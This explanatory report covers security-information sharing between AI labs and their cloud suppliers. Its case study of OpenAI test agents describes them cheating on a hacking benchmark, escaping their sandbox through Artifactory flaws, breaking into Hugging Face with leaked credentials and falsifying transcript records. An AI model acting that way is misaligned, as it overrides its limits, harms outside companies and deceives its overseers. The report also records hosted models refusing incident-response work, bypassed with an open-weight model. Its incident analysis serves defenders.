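# How AI labs and their cloud providers share security information and respond to incidents

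## Who runs the computers that AI labs depend on

AI labs are the companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training a model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and answering users' requests afterwards takes more chips. Few labs own that much equipment, so most rent it from hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle), and from neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out GPUs, the graphics chips that run most AI work.

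A lab's most valuable asset is its trained models' "weights", the very large files of numbers that make up the models, and these are usually stored on another company's computers. A security incident occurs when a person or an AI agent gains unauthorised access to systems or data, or disrupts them. It can start at the lab, at the company that owns the computers, or at a third firm that both depend on, and the first to notice it may not be the one with the most to lose. What the others learn, and how soon, depends on contracts, the law and the companies' commercial relationships.

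### From the application down to the building

A bank that runs a customer chatbot probably does not run the AI model behind it. The chatbot sends customers' questions to an inference provider, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Together and Fireworks AI specialise in this, and the hyperscalers do it too. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that more than 100,000 customers were running its Claude models through Bedrock, Amazon's inference service.

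An inference provider keeps models loaded on GPUs, often rented ones, and reaches those GPUs through the cloud company's control systems. The Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, divides these systems into those that allocate processing power, those that store data (including model weights), those that log activity, and those that control which people and programs can access what. These systems run on top of the hardware, which consists of servers, the network that joins them, and chips. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. The data centre that houses, powers and cools the hardware may have yet another owner.

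A tenant is a company whose work runs on a cloud provider's machines. In the example, the inference provider is the tenant and the bank is a downstream customer, which means the bank depends on the cloud provider through another company and has no contract with the cloud provider itself. If an intruder gets into the cloud provider's machines, the bank will normally hear of it from the inference provider or from news reports.

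One company often operates in several of these layers. Amazon designs chips, runs a cloud and sells access to models. SpaceX owns data centres in Memphis and rents out computing from them. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, traced its AI revenue to those leases, its own Grok models and its purchase of Cursor, a coding application. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), divides the AI sector by function into models, computing, hardware and delivery, and argues that no company can defend itself alone because weaknesses cross company boundaries. That seems right but incomplete, because warnings pass between firms, and a firm that works in three of those functions has reasons from each to share or withhold them.

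### Who rents from whom

Anthropic's suppliers are the easiest to list because the company announces its deals and, in October 2026, filed to sell shares to the public. It calls Amazon its primary cloud provider, but in May 2026 it named five large arrangements at once, with Amazon, with Google and the chip company Broadcom, with Microsoft and Nvidia, with the neocloud Fluidstack, and with SpaceX. The SpaceX arrangement covers the entire capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has over 220,000 GPUs.

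The SpaceX deal then grew very fast. According to SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quoted in May, the price was $1.25 billion a month and the deal had been extended to a second site, Colossus II. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quoted later terms from Anthropic's October filing, under which the deal was worth up to $120.5 billion in all. The price would be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December.

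CoreWeave reported in its results, carried by Business Wire in November 2025, that a new deal worth up to $6.5 billion had brought OpenAI's total commitments to the company to about $22.4 billion. CoreWeave had also signed a deal with Meta, which builds its own data centres but wanted additional capacity.

Hyperscalers also rent computing capacity from other companies. CoreWeave (2025) told investors that it had signed a sixth contract with an unnamed "leading hyperscaler", and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported multibillion-dollar deals between CoreWeave and both Microsoft and Google. Google also rents from SpaceX, for about $920 million a month according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). The market is growing, and CoreWeave's backlog of contracted work stood at $55.6 billion in September 2025. *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest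 Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the backlog at about $132.5 billion a year later.

| Tenant | Supplier | Size of the arrangement | Where stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Over $100 billion across ten years; up to 5 gigawatts | Anthropic, April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Google and Broadcom | 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | $30 billion of Azure capacity | Anthropic, May 2026 |
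| Anthropic | Fluidstack | $50 billion of US infrastructure | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Anthropic's filing, in Cape Fear Advisors, October 2026 |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Up to about $22.4 billion | Business Wire, November 2025 |
| Meta | CoreWeave | Up to about $14.2 billion | Business Wire, November 2025 |
| Google | SpaceX | About $920 million a month | Stanciuc, October 2026 |

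A hyperscaler that rents machines from a neocloud may run its own customers' work on them, so a lab with a Microsoft contract could depend on equipment and technicians under CoreWeave's control. A single intrusion at CoreWeave could also concern OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google at once, and each would rely on a separate agreement to find out about it.

### Supplier, customer, investor and competitor at once

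Google supplies Anthropic with computing, sells access to Claude through its own cloud, competes with Anthropic through the Gemini models, and owns shares in the company. Fortune (2026) named Google and Amazon as the early investors with the most to gain when Anthropic goes public. Amazon had invested $8 billion by April 2026. It then announced another $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more to follow, and Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists investments of up to $5 billion from Microsoft and up to $10 billion from Nvidia alongside Anthropic's Azure commitment. Cloud providers can also get financing from their customers. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes CoreWeave's customers as a growing source of its finance because they pay for computing before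 they receive it.

Each of these roles bears differently on whether a company will own up to a breach.

A supplier that admits to a breach gives its customers a reason to leave. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and it can leave on 90 days' notice after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027. Admitting to a serious breach in Memphis would therefore be very expensive for SpaceX. It would probably be even more expensive if Anthropic heard about the breach from someone else, so SpaceX also has a reason to disclose it. Labs have a similar reason to stay quiet, because SpaceX has the same right to end the contracts. In a letter to the US securities regulator that Cape Fear Advisors quoted, SpaceX argued that other customers, or its own models, could easily take up the capacity. A lab that has let an intruder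 onto its supplier's machines may hesitate to report it to a supplier with other uses for them.

A cloud company that owns part of a lab wants to know early about anything that threatens the lab, and has good reason to tell the lab what it knows. It has much less reason to want the public to know, since bad news about the lab lowers the value of its stake. If the fault lay in its own cloud, the news also hurts its cloud business. Owning shares doesn't necessarily give the company much control over the lab. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock held primarily by "strategic business partners". A partner with that kind of stock has to secure any right to security information by contract.

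Competition affects what a warning includes more than whether it is sent. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while it rented out capacity across both Colossus sites to Anthropic. To be useful to the engineers who receive it, an incident report has to describe which machines the intruder reached, what was running on them, how the accounts were connected and what was taken. A competitor would want that information even if there had been no incident. A lab that rents from a competitor may therefore be tempted to send a short, accurate notice that lets the provider record that it was notified but doesn't contain enough detail for it to search its own logs for the intruder.

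The contracts show that companies have a motive to withhold security information, but only actual incidents can show whether they act on it. Sources also disagree somewhat about how much power the labs have. The Atlantic Council holds that the organisations building the most consequential AI systems cannot demand transparency from their infrastructure providers. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, who test neoclouds for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (2026) that labs' security chiefs join contract negotiations and get strict limits on what the provider's staff may access. Both accounts could be true, since a customer that supplies a third of a company's revenue can ask for nearly anything, while a bank with a chatbot cannot. But the concessions that Nanos and colleagues describe concern access to the lab's systems, and a lab could win all of them without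 learning anything more about faults in the provider's systems.

### Shared responsibility, and what each side can see

Cloud contracts divide security work between the provider and the customer, which the industry calls shared responsibility. Roughly, the provider secures the building, the hardware and the control systems, and the customer secures what it puts on them and the keys to its own accounts. The division depends on the service. A company that rents empty machines secures the operating system and all the software that runs on it, while one that buys inference as a managed service has little to secure beyond its own accounts and data.

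When someone steals a model's weights from machines that a lab rents, responsibility usually depends on how the thief got in. If one of the lab's engineers leaves a credential (a key, token or password that gives a person or program access to a system) in a file that later becomes public, a stranger can use it to log in and copy the weights. The failure is then the lab's, because the cloud provider's systems worked as designed when they admitted someone with a valid credential. If the lab protects its credentials but another tenant on the same server breaks out of its own compartment and copies the weights, the failure is the provider's, because the provider is responsible for keeping tenants apart, which engineers call isolation.

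The evidence is in different places, though. With the leaked key, the provider's control systems hold the best record of the theft: each request, its time, the network address it came from, and the volume of data that went out. But the provider can't tell the thief from an employee. The lab could tell immediately that nobody on its staff should be copying the weights at three in the morning, provided it had turned on the right logs and somebody was reading them.

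If the isolation between tenants on a shared server fails, the lab may have no record of the intrusion, because its logs cover only what happens inside its own compartment and the intruder entered through the layer beneath it. The provider can see strange behaviour on the physical server and on the network that manages the hardware, but it does not usually know which of a tenant's files matter, and on a well-run system it should not be able to open them. The provider knows who the other tenant is, but it probably owes that tenant confidentiality as well, which makes it slow to tell the lab.

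An investigator would want to see the customer's and the provider's records together, but the division of responsibility only settles who has to repair the fault, and perhaps who pays. In the case of the leaked key, the provider has had no breach of its own to announce, even though its logs hold the decisive evidence. Some incidents also involve both parties. If a stolen credential belongs to one of the provider's technicians and opens the storage of forty tenants, then forty companies have suffered an incident that none of them could have prevented and few could have detected. Inference providers have both roles, since they are tenants of a cloud and providers to everyone who uses their service.

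How a lab rents servers affects what can be observed on them. On shared machines, only software separates the tenants using the same server. Nanos and colleagues tested 25 providers in 2026 and found that this separation failed at some of them. With "bare metal", the customer rents whole servers that no other tenant uses. According to Nanos and colleagues, the leading labs rent bare metal and generally give the neocloud's operator read-only access to their systems.

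That keeps other tenants off the same server, which is a real gain, but separate servers may still share a network, a storage system and the controllers that switch machines on and off. The provider also sees less of the tenant's machines, so it can detect fewer problems on the tenant's behalf. A lab that shuts the operator out takes on nearly all the work of detecting problems inside those machines. For a lab with a large security team, this is very likely the right choice. A small company that did the same might have nobody monitoring its machines.

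### Three kinds of information

Companies that talk about "sharing security information" may mean any of three things, which go to different people by different routes.

An incident notice is a report to a particular company that something has happened to its systems or data. These notices are usually confidential and go to those affected, and sometimes to a regulator, as contracts and reporting laws require. When notice has to pass through a chain of contracts, each one adds delay. For example, if each contract allowed three days for notice, a customer three contracts away from the breach could wait nine days even if every company met its deadline.

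Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw that somebody could use to cause an incident, even if nobody has. The person who finds the flaw normally tells the software's maker first. An embargo may follow, during which selected companies know of the flaw and prepare repairs before the public hears. Nvidia runs a programme that gives companies this early notice, and Nanos and colleagues urge neoclouds to join it, because a cloud company outside it starts work on the same day as attackers. When the flaw is published, it normally gets a CVE, a public identifier that lets everyone who runs the software track the flaw and patch it.

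CVEs provide very little information about incidents. According to the Atlantic Council, the main US database listed 339,010 vulnerabilities in March 2026, while the government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have used held 1,551, fewer than one in two hundred. When a flaw is in a cloud provider's own service and can be fixed without customers doing anything, the provider may never publish a CVE. A flaw without a CVE cannot enter the government's catalogue, even if attackers have used it.

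Threat intelligence is information about attackers' methods, the network addresses they work from, and the traces they leave behind. It is the only one of the three that companies would naturally share with competitors, because it is useful to companies that have not been attacked yet. Security teams who know each other share it directly or through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which collects it from companies in one sector and distributes it among them. A contributor can often leave out the victim's name. Competitors who exchange information still worry about lawsuits and antitrust law, and the US Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly to protect them from both.

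One break-in can call for three kinds of information sharing. If a tenant uses a software flaw to break out of its compartment, the provider owes the lab notice. The software's maker needs a technical report that leaves out information about the lab. The maker will then alert other clouds that run the software, perhaps weeks later and under embargo. The intruder's network addresses and methods would help those clouds the same night, but the provider is least likely to have a duty to share that information.

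## OpenAI, Hugging Face and Modal in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can write working attacks on known software flaws. They got out of OpenAI's sealed test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the program that supplied them with software packages. They ran much of the attack from a container (a compartment for running code) that somebody had rented from Modal, a New York company that provides cloud computing for AI work.

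Hugging Face detected the agents and shut them out without knowing whose they were. OpenAI worked that out a week later, and Modal's name became public a week after that.

### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which gives times in UTC. Hugging Face probably detected the attack on Monday 13 July, a date inferred from two sources. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the IT company noze's summary of a later forensic report, puts the agents' last action at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access.

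Accounts also differ on how OpenAI discovered its own part. Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, relayed a Reuters report that staff found evidence in system logs on the weekend of 18 July and contacted Hugging Face on the 20th. OpenAI complained of inaccuracies in Reuters' earlier coverage but, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agent Breached Second Company, Report Says*, declined to specify them. The August report puts the first alert at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July and the exchange that settled the matter on the 20th. One sentence in the report could be read as putting the first approach to Hugging Face late on the 19th. The detailed narrative puts it on the 20th, which is probably right because OpenAI wrote that narrative from its own logs.

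The fourth company involved is JFrog, which makes Artifactory, the package program with the flaws. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory. A blank cell below means the published accounts contain nothing new for that party.

| 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Modal | JFrog | Law enforcement | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | One team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | | | | | |
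| 27 June | Gets an alert; on-call staff let the test run on | | | | | |
| 5–6 July | Finds agents in control of Artifactory and rebuilds it | | | Learns of one flaw | | |
| 13 July | | Has detected the agents and cuts them off | | | | |
| 16 July | | Publishes a notice, attacker unknown | | | Has Hugging Face's report | Learns of the attack |
| 17 July | Has read the notice; asks about its own data | Hears from OpenAI as a customer | | | | |
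| 19 July | Gets an alert about its own systems; starts stopping the tests | | | | | |
| 20 July | Links its agents to the attack | Learns whose agents they were | | | | |
| 21 July | Publishes a statement | | | Has by now heard of the flaw used in the escape | | Learns that the agents were OpenAI's |
| 23 July | | | | | FBI declines to comment | |
| 27 July | | Publishes a technical timeline | | Announces fixes | | Learns that the flawed program was JFrog's |
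| 28 July | Discloses the use of four accounts on outside services | | Confirms that the agents used a customer's open endpoint | | | Learns of Modal's part |
| 26 August | Publishes its full report | | | | | Learns that staff had warnings in May and June |

The intervals are easier to compare side by side.

| From | To | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July, 00:06 | OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 11 days 12 hours |
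| Agents first extract Hugging Face's secrets, 11 July, 04:38 | Agents' last recorded action there, 13 July, 14:14 | 2 days 10 hours |
| Hugging Face cuts the agents off, 13 July | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | 7 days |
| Hugging Face's public notice, 16 July | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | OpenAI's public statement, 21 July | 1 day |
| Agents first run code in the Modal customer's container, 9 July | Press names Modal, 28 July | 19 days |
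| OpenAI's public statement, 21 July | Press names Modal, 28 July | 7 days |
| OpenAI's June alert, 27 June | OpenAI describes it in public, 26 August | 60 days |

OpenAI went public quickly once it knew about the incident. Most of the delay came earlier, when OpenAI had the evidence in its own systems but had not recognised it.

### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem weeks before the break-in. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board that agents had improvised by leaving files in Artifactory. The team also noticed agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided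 that the test could continue.

Artifactory then failed on 4 July under the load from the agents' activity. Responders took it offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it after finding that agents had gained administrator control. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July response were unaware of the message board and its importance. But the people who had answered the June alert had identified it eight days earlier. The first failure to share information was therefore between teams in the same company, and no contract, competitor or lawyer prevented them from sharing it. A rule requiring labs to warn their suppliers would not have helped at this point, because the people responsible for sending the warning didn't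 know there was anything to warn about.

An earlier incident could have given Hugging Face its own warning. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI found no evidence that this led to the July attack, in which the agents used other credentials. But the agents in May had used other people's accounts without authorisation 46 days before the break-in, and OpenAI's report doesn't mention anyone notifying Hugging Face at the time. If notified, Hugging Face could have revoked the six users' exposed credentials and searched its public pages for more. The agents in July found their 14 working credentials in a public Hugging Face dataset.

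An alert about the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own research computers finally led the company to investigate. According to OpenAI, those attacks did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, when they lost access to Hugging Face, there would have been no such alert, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what they had done.

OpenAI has since extended a system that monitors its models' written reasoning, and says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company aims to notify its own staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Its commitment to outsiders is weaker. The new response plan will set out who decides on "affected-party notifications where appropriate", but the report gives no deadline for them.

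### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face didn't detect the agents right away either. Several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, but according to noze, nobody connected them or raised their priority in time. The agents did most of their work over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

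In a prompt notice on 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish. It acknowledged that it did not know which model was behind the attack, and said it had told law enforcement. It was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and it sensibly advised users to replace their access tokens. The notice described the attacker's methods but gave no network addresses, hostnames or account names that a company could search for to check whether the attacker was its own AI system.

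OpenAI read it and asked the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this enquiry to 16 July, while OpenAI's report gives 17 July. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators were working on what they thought was a separate problem when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that its investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory and the name of the account on that outside service.

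By 20 July, Hugging Face had evidence pointing to OpenAI by name. OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face found the hostname or understood it, and this may have happened late, since there were more than 17,000 recorded actions to sort through. But if Hugging Face already had the account name when the two companies were in contact on 17 July, passing it on would probably have been enough for OpenAI to find the agents' activity, because they had been using that account since 9 July through systems that OpenAI could search.

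A quicker match would also have helped OpenAI. On the afternoon of 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from a store in OpenAI's cloud systems and took full control of a research cluster.

Hugging Face had decent reasons to leave such details out of a public notice. The attacker might have been reading, and a hostname that turns up in an attack often belongs to another victim. Those reasons are much weaker for a private message to the security team of the company that owns the hostname. The case therefore supports searching the evidence from an attack for other companies' names and asking each company about it early, before knowing whether that company is a victim, a bystander or the source.

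Even after 20 July, each company needed the other's records. Hugging Face could list what the agents had opened, and by 27 July it had published a forensic timeline in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the only customer content reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym and a sister test, CyberGym. It was harder for Hugging Face to establish where copies had ended up. OpenAI's records show that a private CyberGym file of 731 megabytes arrived in OpenAI's research environment on 12 July, and that agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

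OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July, under a title that presented the two companies as partners in the response. It wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which was true of the activity on OpenAI's own computers. It did not mention the warnings of May and June. Later dated updates corrected or narrowed parts of the account. For example, the first version referred to a "pre-release model", which OpenAI later described as a research prototype it had never meant to release. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, defends dating corrections because this preserves a record of what a company knew at each stage, which silent corrections destroy. In OpenAI's defence, I think an early statement with gaps was far more useful to defenders than a complete one five weeks later.

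### Who owed notice to whom at Modal

In its late July accounts, Hugging Face described the container that the agents worked from but did not name the company that hosted it. Reuters identified the host as Modal on 28 July, and Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed this to reporters the same day. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports his explanation that a Modal customer had published an "unauthenticated endpoint", an internet address through which anyone could run code in the customer's containers without logging in. Bubna said that the agents used this endpoint and that Modal's platform "was not compromised in any way".

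Modal's statement that its platform was not breached is very likely correct. OpenAI reported that its agents gained full control inside the customer's container but did not get into the platform beneath it, and nothing the agents did from there required deeper access. OpenAI cites Modal's assurance on this point, so the two companies' statements are not fully independent. Under the usual division of responsibility, the customer was responsible for the access it had left open, and Modal had no breach to announce.

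The distinction did little to help Hugging Face. The attack came from a machine in Modal's cloud, and at one point the agents enrolled that machine in Hugging Face's private network. Four parties could have warned someone.

OpenAI had the clearest obligation to notify those affected, at least morally, because its agents did the damage and its logs recorded where they had been. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to notify service owners directly". Modal is a service owner, so the customer whose container the agents took over would depend on Modal to pass the message on.

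The customer should have told Modal and Hugging Face if it knew, but it may not have known. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from an unnamed source, that the container was connected to CyberGym. Modal declined to comment on the connection. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley researchers behind CyberGym, told Bloomberg he did not know who had set up the container. Developers run several versions of the test, and anyone could have put one online.

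Only Modal was certain to know who the customer was, because it had the account. It probably also had records of the container's traffic from 9 July onwards. Bubna's statements to Axios, Fortune and Bloomberg don't specify when Modal learned of the attack or who told it, so it is impossible to say whether Modal was slow to act or didn't know about the attack until the end.

Hugging Face knew about the container early. While it was fighting off the agents, it recovered some of their logs from the container and based its forensic reconstruction on them. Calling Modal then could have preserved the rest of the evidence and closed the endpoint. Hugging Face may well have called, but the summary that Schneier quotes doesn't mention it.

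Modal's records would still be useful. According to noze's summary of the forensic timeline, the agents were running commands with full control of the container from 04:01 on 9 July. According to OpenAI's report, they first ran code there at 08:30 and gained full control at 11:34. The difference doesn't change the story much, but OpenAI and Hugging Face were reconstructing events on a machine that neither owned, and Modal's logs could show which times are right.

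Another company, a storage service that OpenAI's report calls "Organization 1", remains anonymous. From 9 to 13 July, agents used one customer's leaked credential to store stolen data and attack tools there. OpenAI found no sign of harm beyond that account. There is a fair case for leaving the name out, since the service did nothing wrong and publicity would hurt it for a customer's leak. But its other customers have no way of knowing to check their own accounts. Modal's experience suggests that a host can withstand being named if it explains promptly and specifically what happened.

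### The maker of the flawed program

OpenAI told JFrog before anyone else outside the company. It reported the first Artifactory flaw to JFrog on 6 July, a day after its responders discovered what agents had done with the flaw and two weeks before it told Hugging Face anything. This was ordinary vulnerability disclosure, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) set out a procedure for it. Notifying a company that OpenAI's own agents had broken into it was a different task, and in July OpenAI's staff worked out much of it as they went.

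The report to JFrog did not prevent the escape, because the agents got out through a different flaw, which nobody had yet found. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) praises OpenAI for immediate disclosure and says that OpenAI was running "a fully patched system" within two days of the first security event. If that event was the outage of 4 July, the system was patched only against known flaws, and the agents had got through it again by 8 July.

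JFrog's other customers most needed the information because, although JFrog updates its cloud service itself, companies that run their own copy of Artifactory have to install the fix. On 27 July, three weeks after it first heard from OpenAI, JFrog announced that it had released a fix and notified these companies. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight CVEs in the release notes. Three weeks is a short time to find, test and distribute that many fixes, but OpenAI's agents had been exploiting one of the flaws since 26 June, and attackers elsewhere could have found it too.

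### The forensic work that hosted models refused

Hugging Face had to decode thousands of disguised commands to find out what the agents had taken. It first sent them to leading commercial AI models hosted by other companies. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because, Hugging Face said, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". According to noze's summary of the later forensic report, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

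Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. With it, Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, rather than the days it would have expected.

Decoding the data that the agents sent out let Hugging Face warn more owners of stolen credentials. The agents had scrambled much of this data, and a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered. A company that stopped there would have revoked only that quarter of the stolen credentials and would not have warned the other owners.

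On 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI announced that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which gives approved security teams fuller use of its models' hacking skills. The approval would also not have prevented refusals by Anthropic's models. A company that wants hosted models available in an emergency has to get approval from each provider beforehand, and could reasonably ask for this in its contracts.

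The filters have some justification, because an attacker can claim to be a victim and send a request with much the same text. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

A second reason to follow that advice is that the logs contained live credentials, and a company that pastes such logs into a hosted model gives those credentials to another firm during a breach. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. If it had used an OpenAI model and the filters had let the requests through, it would have sent its evidence to the company responsible. But a small company may not be able to afford the hardware for a capable model, or may not have anyone who knows how to run one.

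### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two research groups that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

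OpenAI limited the period under review to 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the sightings in May and the discovery on 19 and 20 July. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its safeguards and its planned repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not test its claims. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work, although the investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. When OpenAI knew and why it took so long are the parts of the timeline of most interest to other companies, and they still depend on OpenAI's own account. CrowdStrike, a security company, did check key findings, but OpenAI had retained it to assist its lawyers, an arrangement that often keeps the results confidential.

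The investigators could see the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face could not. Hugging Face had inferred from its logs that the agents came to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted clues about how the test was scored. A victim needs to know what an intruder was looking for to judge what the intruder might have taken, and in this case only the lab had that evidence.

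The investigators also found reasons to treat a lab's records with care. The first batches of data were incomplete, and OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps. In about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, agents had falsified the record, making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. The falsifications they found were small tests, and they could not rule out having missed better falsifications.

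OpenAI wrote in its own report that no such attempt it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This seems to conflict with the altered outputs that Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, though the two may be describing different logs. Either way, a company that receives transcripts from a lab after an incident should compare them with its own records, as Hugging Face did when it matched the logs from the Modal container against its own platform's logs.

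### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. In August, OpenAI had attributed the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and said its controls had suited the threats it understood at the time. It also conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

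If foreseeability is the issue, the warnings of late May, 27 June and 5 July matter a great deal, and the public knows about them in this detail because OpenAI published them. Lawyers at other labs will notice that, whatever the court decides. Wijk and colleagues write that a related worry, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, influenced some of their drafting choices. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had also been asking OpenAI and Anthropic about containment. A lab that expects its candid disclosures to be used in a legal complaint will be tempted to disclose less. That would hurt companies like Hugging Face and Modal, which have no other way to find out what happened on the lab's side.

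### One testing vendor, three labs

The July test ran on OpenAI's own systems, but labs also pay outside firms to test their models. On 11 August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at all three labs involved one such firm, Irregular. According to Dubach, OpenAI described its incident with Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

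When an agent gets out of a test, the lab sees only that one failure and may blame its own model or settings. A vendor that runs tests for three labs can see whether the same weakness in the test environment let out models from all three, and could warn the second lab after the first incident. The vendor may also be the first to learn which outside companies the agents reached.

A testing firm has strong reasons not to warn a second client about a failure in the test environment. Each lab probably requires confidentiality about unreleased models, and the labs compete with one another. If the weakness was in the firm's own environment, warning the second client would also amount to admitting fault to the first. The labs could partly solve this by agreeing in advance that a testing firm may tell its other clients about such a failure if it leaves out whose model was involved and how well the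 model performed.

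## The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

Fireworks AI is an inference provider that runs openly available AI models for more than 10,000 customers, including the ride-hailing company Uber, the workplace software company Notion, and Cursor, the coding application that SpaceX bought. Some customers sent Fireworks their data, and some gave it keys to their own storage. Fireworks rented research machines from a cloud company. In October 2026, intruders got into Fireworks twice, once with its internal credentials and once through that cloud company. Uber, Notion and Cursor have each traced a theft of their data to Fireworks. The theft from Cursor led to a tampered copy of an Anthropic product, which as many as 5,000 programmers may have downloaded.

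In July, Hugging Face had to work out for itself which companies it was dealing with. Fireworks knew who its customers were and had a direct relationship with the cloud company, so this case is a better test of how a supplier notifies its customers and how they notify theirs.

### Two breaches and their dates

On 6 October, Fireworks found somebody using its internal credentials without permission (the "credential breach"). On 23 October, attackers broke into the cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, an intruder reached those machines through the provider and ran a program on them (the "hosting breach").

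*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes Fireworks' description of the hosting breach. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) takes Uber's dates from the notice Uber filed with Iowa's attorney general. The rest come mainly from Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) and Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*.

| 2026 | Event | Who learns of it |
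| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 October | Fireworks finds the misuse of its credentials and starts to contain it | Fireworks |
| 7 October | An intruder uses the credentials to reach Uber's data | |
| 9 October | Fireworks tells Uber, which cuts its data connections | Uber |
| 23 October | Attackers breach the cloud provider | Not published |
| 24 October | An intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines through the provider | Not published |
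| 29 October | Cursor finds and removes a tampered extension | Cursor |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders reached a small set of data | Notion |
| 3–4 November | Notion disconnects from Fireworks, then deletes its data there | |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that customer data may be involved | Notion |
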